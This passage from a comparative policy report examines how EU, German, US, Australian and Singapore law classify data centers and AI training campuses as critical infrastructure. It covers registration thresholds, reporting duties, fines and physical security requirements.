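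The exemption may leave data centers better covered on theft. CER's definition of an incident rarely covers the copying of a file, whereas NIS2's includes the loss of confidentiality. Under the 2024 regulation, a data center company must report compromised physical access to a site even if every server keeps running. It may also have to report the theft of its own trade secrets. But if a colocation tenant loses its model weights through its own software, the landlord's duties may not apply, and an AI developer that is only a tenant may fall outside NIS2 altogether.

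The two directives can also make one building answerable to two governments. Jurisdiction under CER depends on where the infrastructure is, while NIS2 places a data center company under the country where it has its main establishment in the EU. A company based in Dublin may have a building in Frankfurt that Germany identifies as critical, while the Irish authority oversees the building's physical security, such as fencing.

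### One power cut under two laws

In early January 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge in Berlin's Lichterfelde district and badly damaged several high-voltage cables. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power for days in the city's longest blackout since the founding of the Federal Republic, according to Legal 500's *Neue Resilienzpflichten für die öffentliche Hand* (2026).

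Suppose a colocation data center serving hospitals and banks had been among those businesses, and both directives had been in full effect. CER would have required the grid company to assess the risk of sabotage to the cable bridge and take proportionate measures against it. Under NIS2, the data center would have had to plan for a power cut, with generators and enough fuel to run them. Both would have had to report to the authorities within a day.

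| | Colocation data center | Power company |
|---|---|---|
| Law on cyber security | NIS2 | NIS2 |
| Law on physical protection | NIS2 | CER |
| What the physical duty protects | Computer systems and their surroundings | The supply of electricity |
| Reports after a physical incident | Within 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Within 24 hours and one month |
| Country in charge of physical protection | Where the company has its main EU establishment | Where the infrastructure is |
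| Maximum fine for physical failures, if the data center is an essential entity | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover | Each country decides |
| State support under CER | Yes, if identified | Yes, if identified |

The power company has two sets of duties, and an attack that combined sabotage with malicious software could oblige it to report under both. To address this, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that companies send CER notifications through a single entry point set up under NIS2. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission could prescribe the form of the notifications, and the 24-hour deadline would stay. The proposal would not change Article 8, which determines which law covers a data center, so it would mainly help companies like the power company.

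### Germany's umbrella law

Germany put the directive into effect with an "umbrella law", the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, on March 17, 2026. According to Schmidt (2026), an article in a German legal journal, the law set the country's first cross-sector minimum standards for the physical protection of critical facilities. Unlike the directive, the law's text, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), classifies facilities first, then places the duties on whoever has decisive influence over a critical one.

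A facility normally counts as critical if it serves at least 500,000 people. Germany's federal states (Länder) thought this far too high and argued unsuccessfully for 150,000, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Schutz wichtiger Anlagen* reported. The law lets the states identify smaller facilities themselves, but only for services that their own authorities supervise. Federal agencies supervise electricity and data storage, so a state cannot add a municipal grid that serves 300,000 people or a data center connected to it. Only the federal interior ministry can add them, case by case.

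No one can determine how many people depend on a given server, so the ministry had to convert the threshold of 500,000 people into technical units. The Bundesministerium des Innern's draft ordinance of May 26, 2026, *Verordnung zur Bestimmung kritischer Anlagen nach dem KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, does this by proportion. It assumes 1.6 million physical servers for a population of 80 million, so 500,000 people correspond to 10,000 servers. The same method gives 15,000 virtual servers, which are simulated machines that share physical ones. For colocation, the draft sets the threshold at 3.5 megawatts of contracted power, but its annex shows no calculation for that figure.

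These units suit ordinary servers better than AI hardware. A machine with eight AI chips counts as one server, so a cloud company could run 9,999 of them, nearly 80,000 chips, without reaching the threshold for physical servers. AI sites would reach the power threshold for colocation sooner. A landlord would reach its 3.5 megawatts with 30 of the 120-kilowatt racks used as an example earlier. The draft's definition of a data center requires room for at least ten racks, so a site with room for only nine of them, enough to bring it under Ofcom in Britain, would not count as a data center in Germany.

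Another clause in the draft matters more for cloud regions because it treats connected IT facilities with a similar purpose and common management as one facility, however far apart they are. Three such buildings with 1.5 megawatts each would together be critical. For hospitals, the draft combines buildings only if they are on the same site.

Data center operators above the threshold must register with Germany's federal civil protection office, giving their contact details and the facility's location, size and public internet addresses. The umbrella law exempts them from almost everything else, including risk assessments, resilience measures, incident reports and the duties of managers. Article 8 allowed Germany to go further within the limits of EU law, but Germany chose not to. The Commission's assessment of national measures, due by July 17, 2027, may show whether any other government has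 done so.

The law applies in full to the data center's power company if the company's facilities are large enough. An operator that registered on July 17, 2026 must assess its risks by mid-April 2027 and have its resilience measures in place a month later. The law's examples include barriers, reinforced façades, surveillance of the surroundings and emergency power. Measures should match the state of the art, but the operator may weigh the cost against the risk and take its own finances into account. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, can require power companies to prove with an audit certificate that they comply.

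The German fines are mild. The umbrella law sets none for lacking a fence or failing to report an incident. In most sectors an operator risks a fine only if it fails to register properly, withholds evidence, refuses entry to inspectors or ignores an order. A hospital that ignores an order to repair its fence can be fined up to €200,000, compared with the €10 million that NIS2 makes possible for an essential data center company. The highest fine under the umbrella law, €1 million, is for refusing to hand over documents that would show whether a facility is critical. Managers can also be liable to their own company for losses they cause by neglecting the required measures. The ministry must review the fines when it first evaluates the law, two years after it took effect.

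A month after the umbrella law took effect, it had had no practical consequences because the ordinances and the registration portal were missing, according to the Rhein-Zeitung report. The cyber security side was further along, with more than 15,000 of an estimated 29,500 organizations registered under the German NIS2 law. In its May draft, the interior ministry still could not estimate what the umbrella law would cost businesses because the detailed requirements did not exist. By summer the government had agreed on changes to the law, so some details of the March text may have changed. *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Born, 2026) called the procedure used for these changes odd-looking. In late November, Legal 500 put the number of operators covered by the law at about 2,000.

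### Late governments and a gap in Ireland

Governments had until October 17, 2024 to turn both directives into national law. On April 29, 2026, the Commission took Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to do this for CER (European Commission, *Commission decides to refer Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain*, 2026). It asked the court to impose financial sanctions on each of them (Water News Europe, *Seven EU countries taken to Court for failing to protect critical entities*).

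The directive does not require governments to announce whether they met the July deadline for identifying critical entities, so it is hard to establish which ones did. Some had at least laid the groundwork. Romania had a law from 2024 and a national coordination center in charge of identification (Lawyers Week, *Deadline Approaching for Identification of Critical Entities in Romania*, 2026). Ireland also passed its rules in 2024, and identification was under way after the government published its strategy on March 19, 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *The EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive*). In the Netherlands, the bill was still before the Senate ten days before the deadline (Shaping Tomorrow, *The Designation Letter*, 2026). Without a law, the Dutch government had little basis for imposing the directive's duties.

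Data centers depend more on the other directive, NIS2, which governments were also late in adopting. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for being more than 20 months late, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Commission asked for a lump sum and daily penalties until each country complied. France, Spain and the Netherlands were late in adopting both directives, so neither was fully in force there.

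At the time of the referral, Ireland had adopted CER but not NIS2. Article 8 exempts Irish data center operators from CER's physical security duties on the grounds that NIS2 imposes equivalent ones, but Irish law did not yet impose them. An older EU cyber security directive, from 2016, covered cloud services but not colocation. The gap could extend beyond Ireland, because NIS2 makes the Irish authorities responsible for data centers in other member states if the companies running them have their main EU establishment in Ireland.

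## Designation of a sector: the United States

In the United States, a company belongs to a critical infrastructure sector because of the work it does, and no official has to notify it. By contrast, EU governments assess each organization and notify the ones they identify as critical, and the UK's bill would require data center operators to register with Ofcom. Sector membership in the United States has mattered little so far because it brings offers of help and almost no duties. Once the rules under a 2022 law take effect, membership will carry a duty to report cyber incidents, and companies will need to know where each sector begins and ends. This will be difficult for data center operators because they have no sector of their own.

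### Sixteen sectors and their lead agencies

The 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause and doesn't name any industries. Presidents drew up the list of sectors. President Obama listed the present 16 in a 2013 order, Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21). In April 2024, President Biden replaced it with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) but kept the same sectors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*.

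| Lead department or agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security, with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security, with Transportation | Transportation systems |
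| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

A sector's lead agency is formally called its sector risk management agency. The law requires it to provide "institutional knowledge and specialized expertise" and to lead or support the sector's security programs, according to the Congressional Research Service. This role doesn't include writing or enforcing rules. A lead agency that also regulates its sector, as the Environmental Protection Agency does with drinking water, gets those powers from other laws.

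The Department of Homeland Security has delegated nine of its ten sectors to CISA, according to congressional testimony by Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (Montgomery 2026). The nine include information technology and communications, the two that matter most for data centers.

### Is NSM-22 still in force?

In NSM-22, Biden acknowledged that voluntary cooperation had not worked well enough and that minimum requirements were necessary, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the drivers seat over critical infrastructure*. A presidential memorandum can direct federal agencies but can't bind private companies, so the requirements would have had to come from regulators with existing powers or from Congress. Biden also told agencies to write new risk plans every two years. In *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from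 21st Century Threats*, CISA promised a national plan for 2025 to replace the one from 2013, but it had not appeared when Montgomery testified in April 2026.

President Trump's March 2025 order on "risk-informed" policy put NSM-22 under review. A year later, the documents meant to carry it out were still unavailable, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The White House does not appear to have replaced NSM-22 by early December 2026. In June, Trump set new policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which rescinded two older directives by name, but not NSM-22. In November, lawyers still treated NSM-22 as a current statement of the 16 sectors, for example in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

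NSM-22 is probably still formally in force, but officials now take their priorities from newer documents. Trump issued a National Resilience Strategy on June 24, 2026, and CISA issued its own strategy on October 26. CISA plans to give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on infrastructure whose loss would have the most serious consequences, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. It will also help the White House compile a register of national risks. If officials consider only the consequences of an outage, a cloud region should rank well above a training campus in that register.

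### What members get

CISA offers free cyber and physical security services to companies in every sector. It also publishes a catalog of software flaws that attackers already exploit and sends alerts through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its program for working with industry. Companies are not required to use the services or act on the catalog or alerts.

Much of the other help comes from industry. Many sectors have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which companies warn each other about attacks. The IT-ISAC, the center for information technology, has data center, cloud, AI and semiconductor companies among its members and takes no government money, according to written testimony by its executive director, Scott Algeier (2026). Members get daily threat reports, more than 330 "playbooks" on how particular attackers work, and a database of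 over 15,000 ransomware incidents. The IT-ISAC counted 746 ransomware attacks on its sector in 2025, up from 300 in 2024, though better tracking may explain some of the increase.

An industry doesn't need official sector status to organize this way. Space systems are not one of the 16 sectors, yet the Space ISAC, founded in 2019, has more than 120 members and agreements with several federal agencies, according to testimony by its board chair (Visner, 2026).

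The government's side of the arrangement has shrunk. Montgomery, who has long argued for more spending on cyber defense, told Congress that, by CISA's own assessment, 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant. He also said the agency was operating at less than half its capacity, a larger shortfall than the vacancy figure suggests. Press reports put staff cuts as high as 95% in the division that deals with industry. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut another $707 million from the agency, leaving it just over $2 billion, although Congress had been moving to reject much of the cut proposed the year before.

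The cuts don't explain all of CISA's shortcomings. Congressional auditors found in 2021 that CISA had never assessed how effective its help for the communications sector was, and it still had not done so as of April 2026.

CISA asked to meet the IT-ISAC's data center group to learn how other services depend on data centers. The CISA staff doing this work then went on furlough during government shutdowns, and the meetings had not taken place by late April 2026. Algeier also called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative a missed opportunity, because the IT-ISAC received its alerts but had never worked with other sectors through it. This lack of joint work is a serious gap because data center failures can spread to banks and hospitals.

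### A forum lost and partly restored

Each sector has a coordinating council of companies and trade associations, and a matching council of government bodies. From 2006 they met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a legal framework that exempted their meetings from the federal law requiring advisory committees to meet in public, so a company could describe a weakness to officials without competitors or reporters in the room.

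In March 2025, Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, abolished CIPAC as part of the Trump administration's cuts to advisory bodies. Officials gave little explanation beyond saying that the council was not flexible enough. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government. More than a year later, according to Algeier, the sector councils had still not met their lead agencies.

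The department announced the replacement on July 1, 2026, under the name Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Its meetings are also exempt from the open-meetings law, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. It will run for two years, and the department can renew it. It allows four types of council:

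- sector councils, much like the old ones;
- cross-sector councils, for problems that arise when one kind of infrastructure depends on another;
- industry councils, for industries that span several sectors;
- regional councils.

An industry council looks like a good fit for data centers because it would let the department bring operators together without a president or Congress creating a new sector.

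Trade groups welcomed the return of a forum but had a reservation because ANCHOR-CI does not include CIPAC's liability protections, as Smart Cities Dive reported. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), an analysis from Montgomery's think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes CIPAC's "legal protections" as preserved. The accounts are compatible, since the only protection the analysis explains is the exemption from public meetings.

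If a data center operator admits at a council meeting that its backup generators failed a test, the exemption keeps the public out of the meeting, but it may not stop a regulator from acting on the admission or a customer from seeking it as evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators pose a greater risk to pipelines and hospitals than to data centers, which have few security regulators in the US. A colocation company faces more risk from its customers, who may have paid for a promise of uninterrupted power.

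Outside the councils, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. It also exempts information they voluntarily give the government from freedom of information requests. Algeier and another witness, Robert Mayer of the telecoms trade group USTelecom, asked Congress in April 2026 to renew the act for the long term. Because it concerns cyber threats, it probably wouldn't protect a company that told officials about a physical weakness, such as a poor fence.

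ANCHOR-CI also shifts power toward the government. Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, whereas CISA's director now has the final say on every member. This could bring the right people together faster in a crisis, but it could also make companies less candid if they suspect that the director favors agreeable members.

### The duty to report incidents

The main duty that follows from sector membership is reporting under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under the rule that CISA proposed in April 2024, a covered company would have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. It would have to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, even if the attack was too minor to require its own report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting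 Requirements Closer* (2026).

Under CIRCIA, a cloud company would have to report a break-in by criminals within 72 hours of concluding that it had happened and had done serious damage. The company would have to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CIRCIA doesn't forbid ransom payments, but the UK government plans to ban its infrastructure providers from making them.

These reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House's regulatory review office on October 1. The text was still not public by December 1, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026). The law firm expects the review to last at least 90 days and the rule to take effect at least 60 days after publication, so the duties would begin around the end of February 2027 at the earliest. Until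 then, private companies report to CISA voluntarily, using a form that the agency updated in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026).

Once the reporting duty applies, CISA will be able to subpoena companies that fail to report, and companies will have to keep records of each incident for two years, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

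CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. That is more than ten times the number Germany expects under NIS2, although the US population is only about four times Germany's. The IT-ISAC objected that CISA would receive more information than it could process, and the staff cuts have strengthened this objection. Companies also complain that they must report the same incident to several agencies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposal would already let a company skip the report to CISA if it had reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

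The proposed rule would cover theft, which the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure leaves out. An incident would count if it "actually jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information without lawful authority and the loss is substantial. A covered AI developer would therefore probably have to report the theft of its model weights to CISA.

### Who would have to report

A company in any of the 16 sectors would be covered if it exceeded the federal size limit for a small business in its industry. A smaller company would be covered if it met a test specific to its sector. In information technology, a smaller company would be covered if it provided IT services to the federal government, sold software that critical infrastructure widely uses, made industrial control equipment, or ran parts of the internet's naming system.

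Sector boundaries come largely from government planning documents. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that many of these date from 2015 and were not written to define who had a legal duty. Vague boundaries did no harm when they only determined which council a company might join, but under CIRCIA a company that misreads them could break the law.

According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the proposal mentions data centers only in its definition of a managed service provider, a company that runs other companies' IT. The analysis concludes that the sector for data centers is unclear and might be information technology or even critical manufacturing. A July 2025 executive order to speed up permits describes AI data centers as essential to national security but doesn't assign them to a sector. CISA may have settled the matter in the final text.

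### The hearing of April 2026

The House subcommittee that oversees CISA took up the question on April 29, 2026, eight weeks after the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers. Its chairman, Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for data centers.

CyberScoop reported that the witnesses gave different answers when members asked about a separate designation. Montgomery suggested a new sector combining data centers and cloud providers, because the same companies own many of both. In his written testimony, he had made the more limited request that CISA explain how data centers and cloud infrastructure fit into the existing sectors, so that Congress could judge whether they need stronger support. The only new sector he proposed there was for space.

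Mayer saw a benefit in a "unique coordinating council" for data centers. Creating a council would be a much smaller step than designating a sector, and in his written testimony he warned against adding layers of bureaucracy. Visner, whose written testimony was about space, agreed that the government should find a way to treat data centers as critical infrastructure and protect them accordingly, calling this "absolutely necessary".

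Algeier took no position on a separate designation. He told the subcommittee that data centers were "integrated already" into discussions of critical infrastructure, and pointed to the IT-ISAC's data center group. He has an interest in the present arrangement because data center companies are among the members whose dues fund his organization. His evidence on membership is still solid, but his written testimony weakens the claim that integration is working, because it describes councils that could not meet and a CISA data center study that had stalled.

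The case for a new sector is that someone would have to write a risk plan for data centers and be accountable for it. The latest public plans for the communications and information technology sectors date from 2015 and 2016, before the boom in AI data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the cloud market, so a sector council could be useful with few members.

However, CISA would probably lead the new sector too, with the same depleted staff. A data center sector, or the AI sector that others have proposed, would not by itself require anyone to build a fence or keep a backup. Montgomery made the same point about space, saying the aim was to organize the government, not to regulate the industry. Designation can also take years. CISA told Congress in 2021 that space should become a sector, and five years later it still wasn't one.

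Mayer's idea now looks the most practical because ANCHOR-CI, created after the hearing, allows an industry council for data centers. An updated plan and enough CISA staff to work with the council would probably help more than adding a seventeenth sector.

### The case of a cloud region

A cloud region that runs AI models for customers belongs mainly to the information technology sector. Montgomery places cloud infrastructure partly in communications as well, since the two industries increasingly share equipment and services. CISA leads both sectors, so the formal answer to Ogles's question is that CISA is responsible for understanding the risk and working with the industry. Sector membership would not determine who could shoot down drones attacking a region.

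The overlap would matter to small providers because CISA proposed no small-business exemption for communications companies, while small cloud companies would be exempt unless they met one of the special tests. A regional cloud firm that also sold network connections might therefore have to report, while a similar firm that didn't sell them would not.

Today, being in a sector gives the region's owner no security or reporting duties, though other laws may require it to report. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four days of deciding that it is material, and certain defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

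Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all have to report, because they far exceed the size threshold for companies that provide computing infrastructure. Customers of the affected cloud region might have to report the same attack, since the proposal also covers serious harm that reaches a company through a supplier. A bank would report as part of the financial sector, which the Treasury leads, and a hospital as part of healthcare, which Health and Human Services leads. One intrusion could therefore produce hundreds of reports to CISA, which might help the agency see how far the damage had spread.

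A colocation company's status is much less certain. A company that rents out only space and power might not count as a computing provider, and a small one could fall below the size limit even if a hospital depended on it. EU governments, by contrast, can consider the hospital's dependence when they decide whether the company is critical.

Even a region that the proposed rule clearly covers could fail without its operator having to report it. In October 2025, a misconfiguration inside one AWS region disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies for less than a day, at a cost that may have run into billions of dollars. Montgomery used this outage to show how much depends on a few data centers. Amazon would probably not have had to report it under the rule, because an engineer's mistake is not an act "without lawful authority". An operator would probably not have to report a cooling failure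 in a heatwave either, though a British data center operator would have to under the UK's bill.

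## Designation of a facility: Australia and Singapore

In Australia, a data center becomes critical because of its customers, and its operator must then appear on a government register and run a security program. Singapore passed a law on October 7, 2026 that will require licenses for data centers above a set electrical capacity and cloud services above a set revenue. Both countries attach duties to a particular asset or service, so a company with two data centers may have security duties at only one. Under the proposed American reporting rule, a colocation company's status instead depends on its industry and size, even if a hospital relies on its building.

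### How a data center becomes critical in Australia

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* originally put duties on companies in electricity, gas, water and ports. The Department of Home Affairs' *Exposure Draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 Explanatory Document* proposed adding data storage and processing, among other sectors, and Parliament added them in 2021. The act now lists eleven sectors, but a company doesn't have duties just because it belongs to one. For example, although space technology is listed, space companies have no duties as such because the government has never specified which space assets the rules apply to, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *SOCI in space* (2026).

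Section 12F of the act sets the test for data centers. An asset is a "critical data storage or processing asset" if a company that sells storage or processing owns or operates it and knowingly uses it wholly or primarily to serve an Australian government body or the operator of another critical asset, such as a bank or a power grid. If the customer is one of these operators, the service must also involve "business critical data", which includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information about the systems that keep the customer's own asset running. The test has no minimum size.

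A landlord often can't tell what data its tenants store, so the law requires tenants to disclose it. Under the 2021 amendments, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, a bank that learns that an outside company handles its business critical data must take reasonable steps to inform that company as soon as practicable, or face a civil penalty. The same duty applies to data companies that are themselves critical, according to *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*, guidance from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre. A cloud company that holds a bank's records in a rented hall must therefore notify its landlord.

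A building's status can change when a bank signs a lease or moves out, even if the building itself does not change. The words "wholly or primarily" also make a mixed building hard to classify. If two of thirty tenants are hospitals, the building as a whole may not qualify, but the data hall that serves them might qualify on its own, because the act's definition of an asset includes systems, computers and premises.

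Under Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024), storage systems that hold a critical operator's business critical data can count as part of the operator's own critical asset, so a bank can't avoid the rules by moving its data in-house.

### The register and the risk program

The register records where a critical asset is, who operates it, and who owns or controls it. Operators and major investors must supply the information and report changes. One purpose is to show officials which foreign companies or governments have influence over an asset. The register is not public, and the act restricts the disclosure of information obtained under it.

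The operator must also adopt and follow a written risk management program. Under the program, it must identify hazards that could seriously affect the asset, then minimize or eliminate the risks as far as reasonably practicable. Because effects on confidentiality count, the operator must consider theft of the stored data as well as outages. The rules under the act group hazards as cyber, personnel, supply-chain, or physical and natural, and the personnel part allows for background checks.

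For physical hazards, the operator must identify the components the asset can't function without, which in a data center might include switchgear and cooling plant. It must let only approved workers and accompanied visitors access those components, plan how to respond to intruders, and test whether its security would detect and delay a break-in. It must also prepare for natural hazards such as floods and bushfires.

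Supply-chain hazards include disruption at a major supplier and misuse of a supplier's privileged access. For example, if a firm maintains chillers by remote login, its bankruptcy could leave them unrepaired, and a dishonest employee could switch them off. The operator's board must approve an annual report to the government on the program. The operator has 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly disrupts the asset and 72 hours to report a less serious one.

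In June 2026 the government introduced tougher program rules for assets it considers high-risk, including electricity, water, gas and broadcasting. Data storage and processing assets remain under the older rules, according to Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The new rules address risks such as foreign ownership and offshore access to critical components or data, and operators have until June 2027 or June 2028 to comply, depending on the requirement.

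According to Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure*, an earlier briefing on the draft rules, the government chose those assets partly because other sectors depend on them and partly because of intelligence assessments. Other sectors also depend on data centers, so the first reason doesn't explain why the government left them out. The intelligence assessments might, but outsiders cannot check them.

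### National significance and the power to step in

The responsible minister can privately declare a critical asset to be a "system of national significance". The home affairs department can then require its operator to write an incident response plan, take part in cyber security exercises, undergo vulnerability assessments, and report to the government on how its systems are running. If necessary, the department can require the operator to install software that sends this information automatically. Because these extra duties all concern cyber security, a nationally significant data center has no stronger duty to keep out physical intruders or withstand an explosion than any other critical data center.

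The government can also step in during a serious incident, which is a more unusual power. With the minister's authorization, officials can demand information from a company and order it to take particular actions. Before authorizing such an order, the minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident properly.

As a last resort in a cyber incident, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, to intervene. The prime minister and defence minister must agree. The agency's staff can then work on the company's computers and, if necessary, take them away. Police may assist, but the act does not authorize force against a person. In a fire or a drone strike, the government can give orders but cannot ask the agency to intervene.

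### Singapore's move from guidelines to licenses

Singapore's industry regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published voluntary security and resilience guidelines for cloud services and data centers in February 2025. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who took the Digital Infrastructure Bill through Parliament, said voluntary measures had raised standards but could not ensure consistent results, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026).

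Recent outages support this argument. In October 2023, a cooling failure at one data center disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail, according to *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a press release from the digital development ministry (MDDI). The ministry also cited a power surge in February 2023 and a fire in September 2024. It attributed none of these incidents to an attacker, so a law limited to cyber security would not have covered them.

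The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) creates two kinds of license. A security and resilience license covers data centers of at least 10 megawatts (MW) that serve outside customers, and cloud services that earn an average of at least S$100 million (about US$78 million) a year from users in Singapore over three years. An energy license covers data centers of at least 3 MW, including those a company runs for its own use, with exemptions for some government, university and utility sites.

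The law measures a data center by its "critical IT load", the most power its design can supply to computing equipment. A half-empty building therefore counts at full capacity. At 120 kilowatts per rack, as in the earlier example, a data center designed for 25 racks has a critical IT load of 3 MW.

Lee (2026) reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers, or roughly 47, will need a security license. The share is high because the buildings are large. The country has more than 1.6 GW of capacity, including 200 MW awarded to four operators in August 2026, an average of about 23 MW per data center.

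The revenue test covers cloud services on which customers run their own software, but not finished software they use online. Selling access to an AI model that the customer can't alter looks more like finished software, so the income might not count. The data center could still need a license at 10 MW, because the capacity test covers those used for any kind of cloud service.

### What a license requires

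A company with a security license must protect its service against physical threats and cyberattacks, reduce the chance of unexpected interruptions, have business continuity and disaster recovery plans, and report certain incidents and disruptions to IMDA. According to Lee, the risks include fires, floods, power cuts and misconfigured systems. In Singapore, a company could therefore have to report an error like the one that disrupted an AWS region in October 2025, though it probably wouldn't have to under the American proposal.

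Regulations and codes of practice have yet to set out the details, and the law takes effect on a date that the minister appoints. Operators then have six months to apply for a license and may keep operating while IMDA considers the application. IMDA can refuse a license on national security grounds.

For most breaches, IMDA can fine a licensed company up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A cloud company that earns S$150 million there could therefore be fined up to S$15 million. The UK's bill sets a lower top rate of 4% but applies it to worldwide turnover, so its maximum is far higher for a global company with a small local business. IMDA can also suspend or revoke a license, which could be worse than a fine for a data center operator.

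The minister can order any person or organization to act against a serious and imminent threat to the country that arises from a threat to a licensed service. Disobeying without a reasonable excuse carries up to ten years in prison. The power depends on a threat to the "continuous provision" of the service, so stealing model weights without interrupting the service would probably not trigger it. The definition used to decide which services need a license is wider, because it treats a loss of confidentiality as harm to the service.

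The 2024 amendments to the Cybersecurity Act already provide for cyber security duties on major data center and cloud services. The new law aligns the two acts' definitions, so that both exclude data centers a company uses only for itself. It also adds online identity checks and the certificates that authenticate websites to the Cybersecurity Act's definition of digital infrastructure. Where both acts require a similar report on a cyber incident, the company will report once, to IMDA, which will pass the information to the Cyber Security Agency.

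### A training campus with one customer abroad

Suppose a 100 MW campus, large enough for about 830 of the 120-kilowatt racks, trains models for a single AI developer in another country.

In Australia, the campus would fail the customer test because the developer is neither an Australian government body nor the operator of an Australian critical asset. The test doesn't depend on capacity, so the campus would also fail at 500 MW, and a 5 MW building used mainly for a state government's records would pass. The minister could still privately declare the campus critical if it mattered enough to Australia's stability, defence or national security. An interrupted training run would do Australians little harm, so the most likely grounds would be the risk of theft or an alliance with the developer's government.

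In Singapore, whether the rules cover a campus depends on who runs it. If a landlord runs it and the developer rents space for its own machines, the campus easily meets the 10 MW threshold. If the campus owner also owns the machines and sells computing time, the building still meets the threshold, but the cloud service does not meet the revenue test because it earns nothing from users in Singapore. If the developer runs the campus only for its own work, the campus needs no security license at any size, whereas Britain's bill would cover it above 10 MW.

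Even for the landlord, passing the capacity test may not be enough, because the law also requires that losing the service would be likely to disrupt a "large number" of businesses. The license described in the government's July consultation covered only services to users in Singapore. The bill introduced in September also covered services provided from Singapore to users abroad, and counted disruption to foreign businesses. Disruption to the foreign developer therefore counts, but one developer is not a large number of businesses. IMDA could also count the firms that use the developer's models, though this argument is weak if those models run elsewhere. However, the ministry said in its September press release that it had set the thresholds to cover data centers whose disruption would significantly affect Singapore, so IMDA may in practice treat size as enough.

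| Site | Critical data asset in Australia? | Security license in Singapore? | Energy license in Singapore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's 5 MW data center, used mainly for government records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bank's own 15 MW data center | Usually, as part of the bank's asset | No | Yes |
| 100 MW campus rented to one foreign developer | No, unless the minister declares it | Yes by size, doubtful by effect | Yes |
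| 100 MW campus that a developer runs for itself | No, unless the minister declares it | No | Yes |

The customer test tracks harm more closely than the capacity test. It covers a small building that a government depends on and leaves out a huge one whose failure few people would notice. But it relies on customers knowing what data they hold and telling their suppliers, which an inspector can't check by looking at the building. Capacity is easy to check from a building's design and doesn't change when a tenant leaves, but it is a crude measure of harm. It becomes less reliable as racks use more power, because a data center can reach 10 MW with fewer customers. Neither test measures how valuable a site's secrets are.

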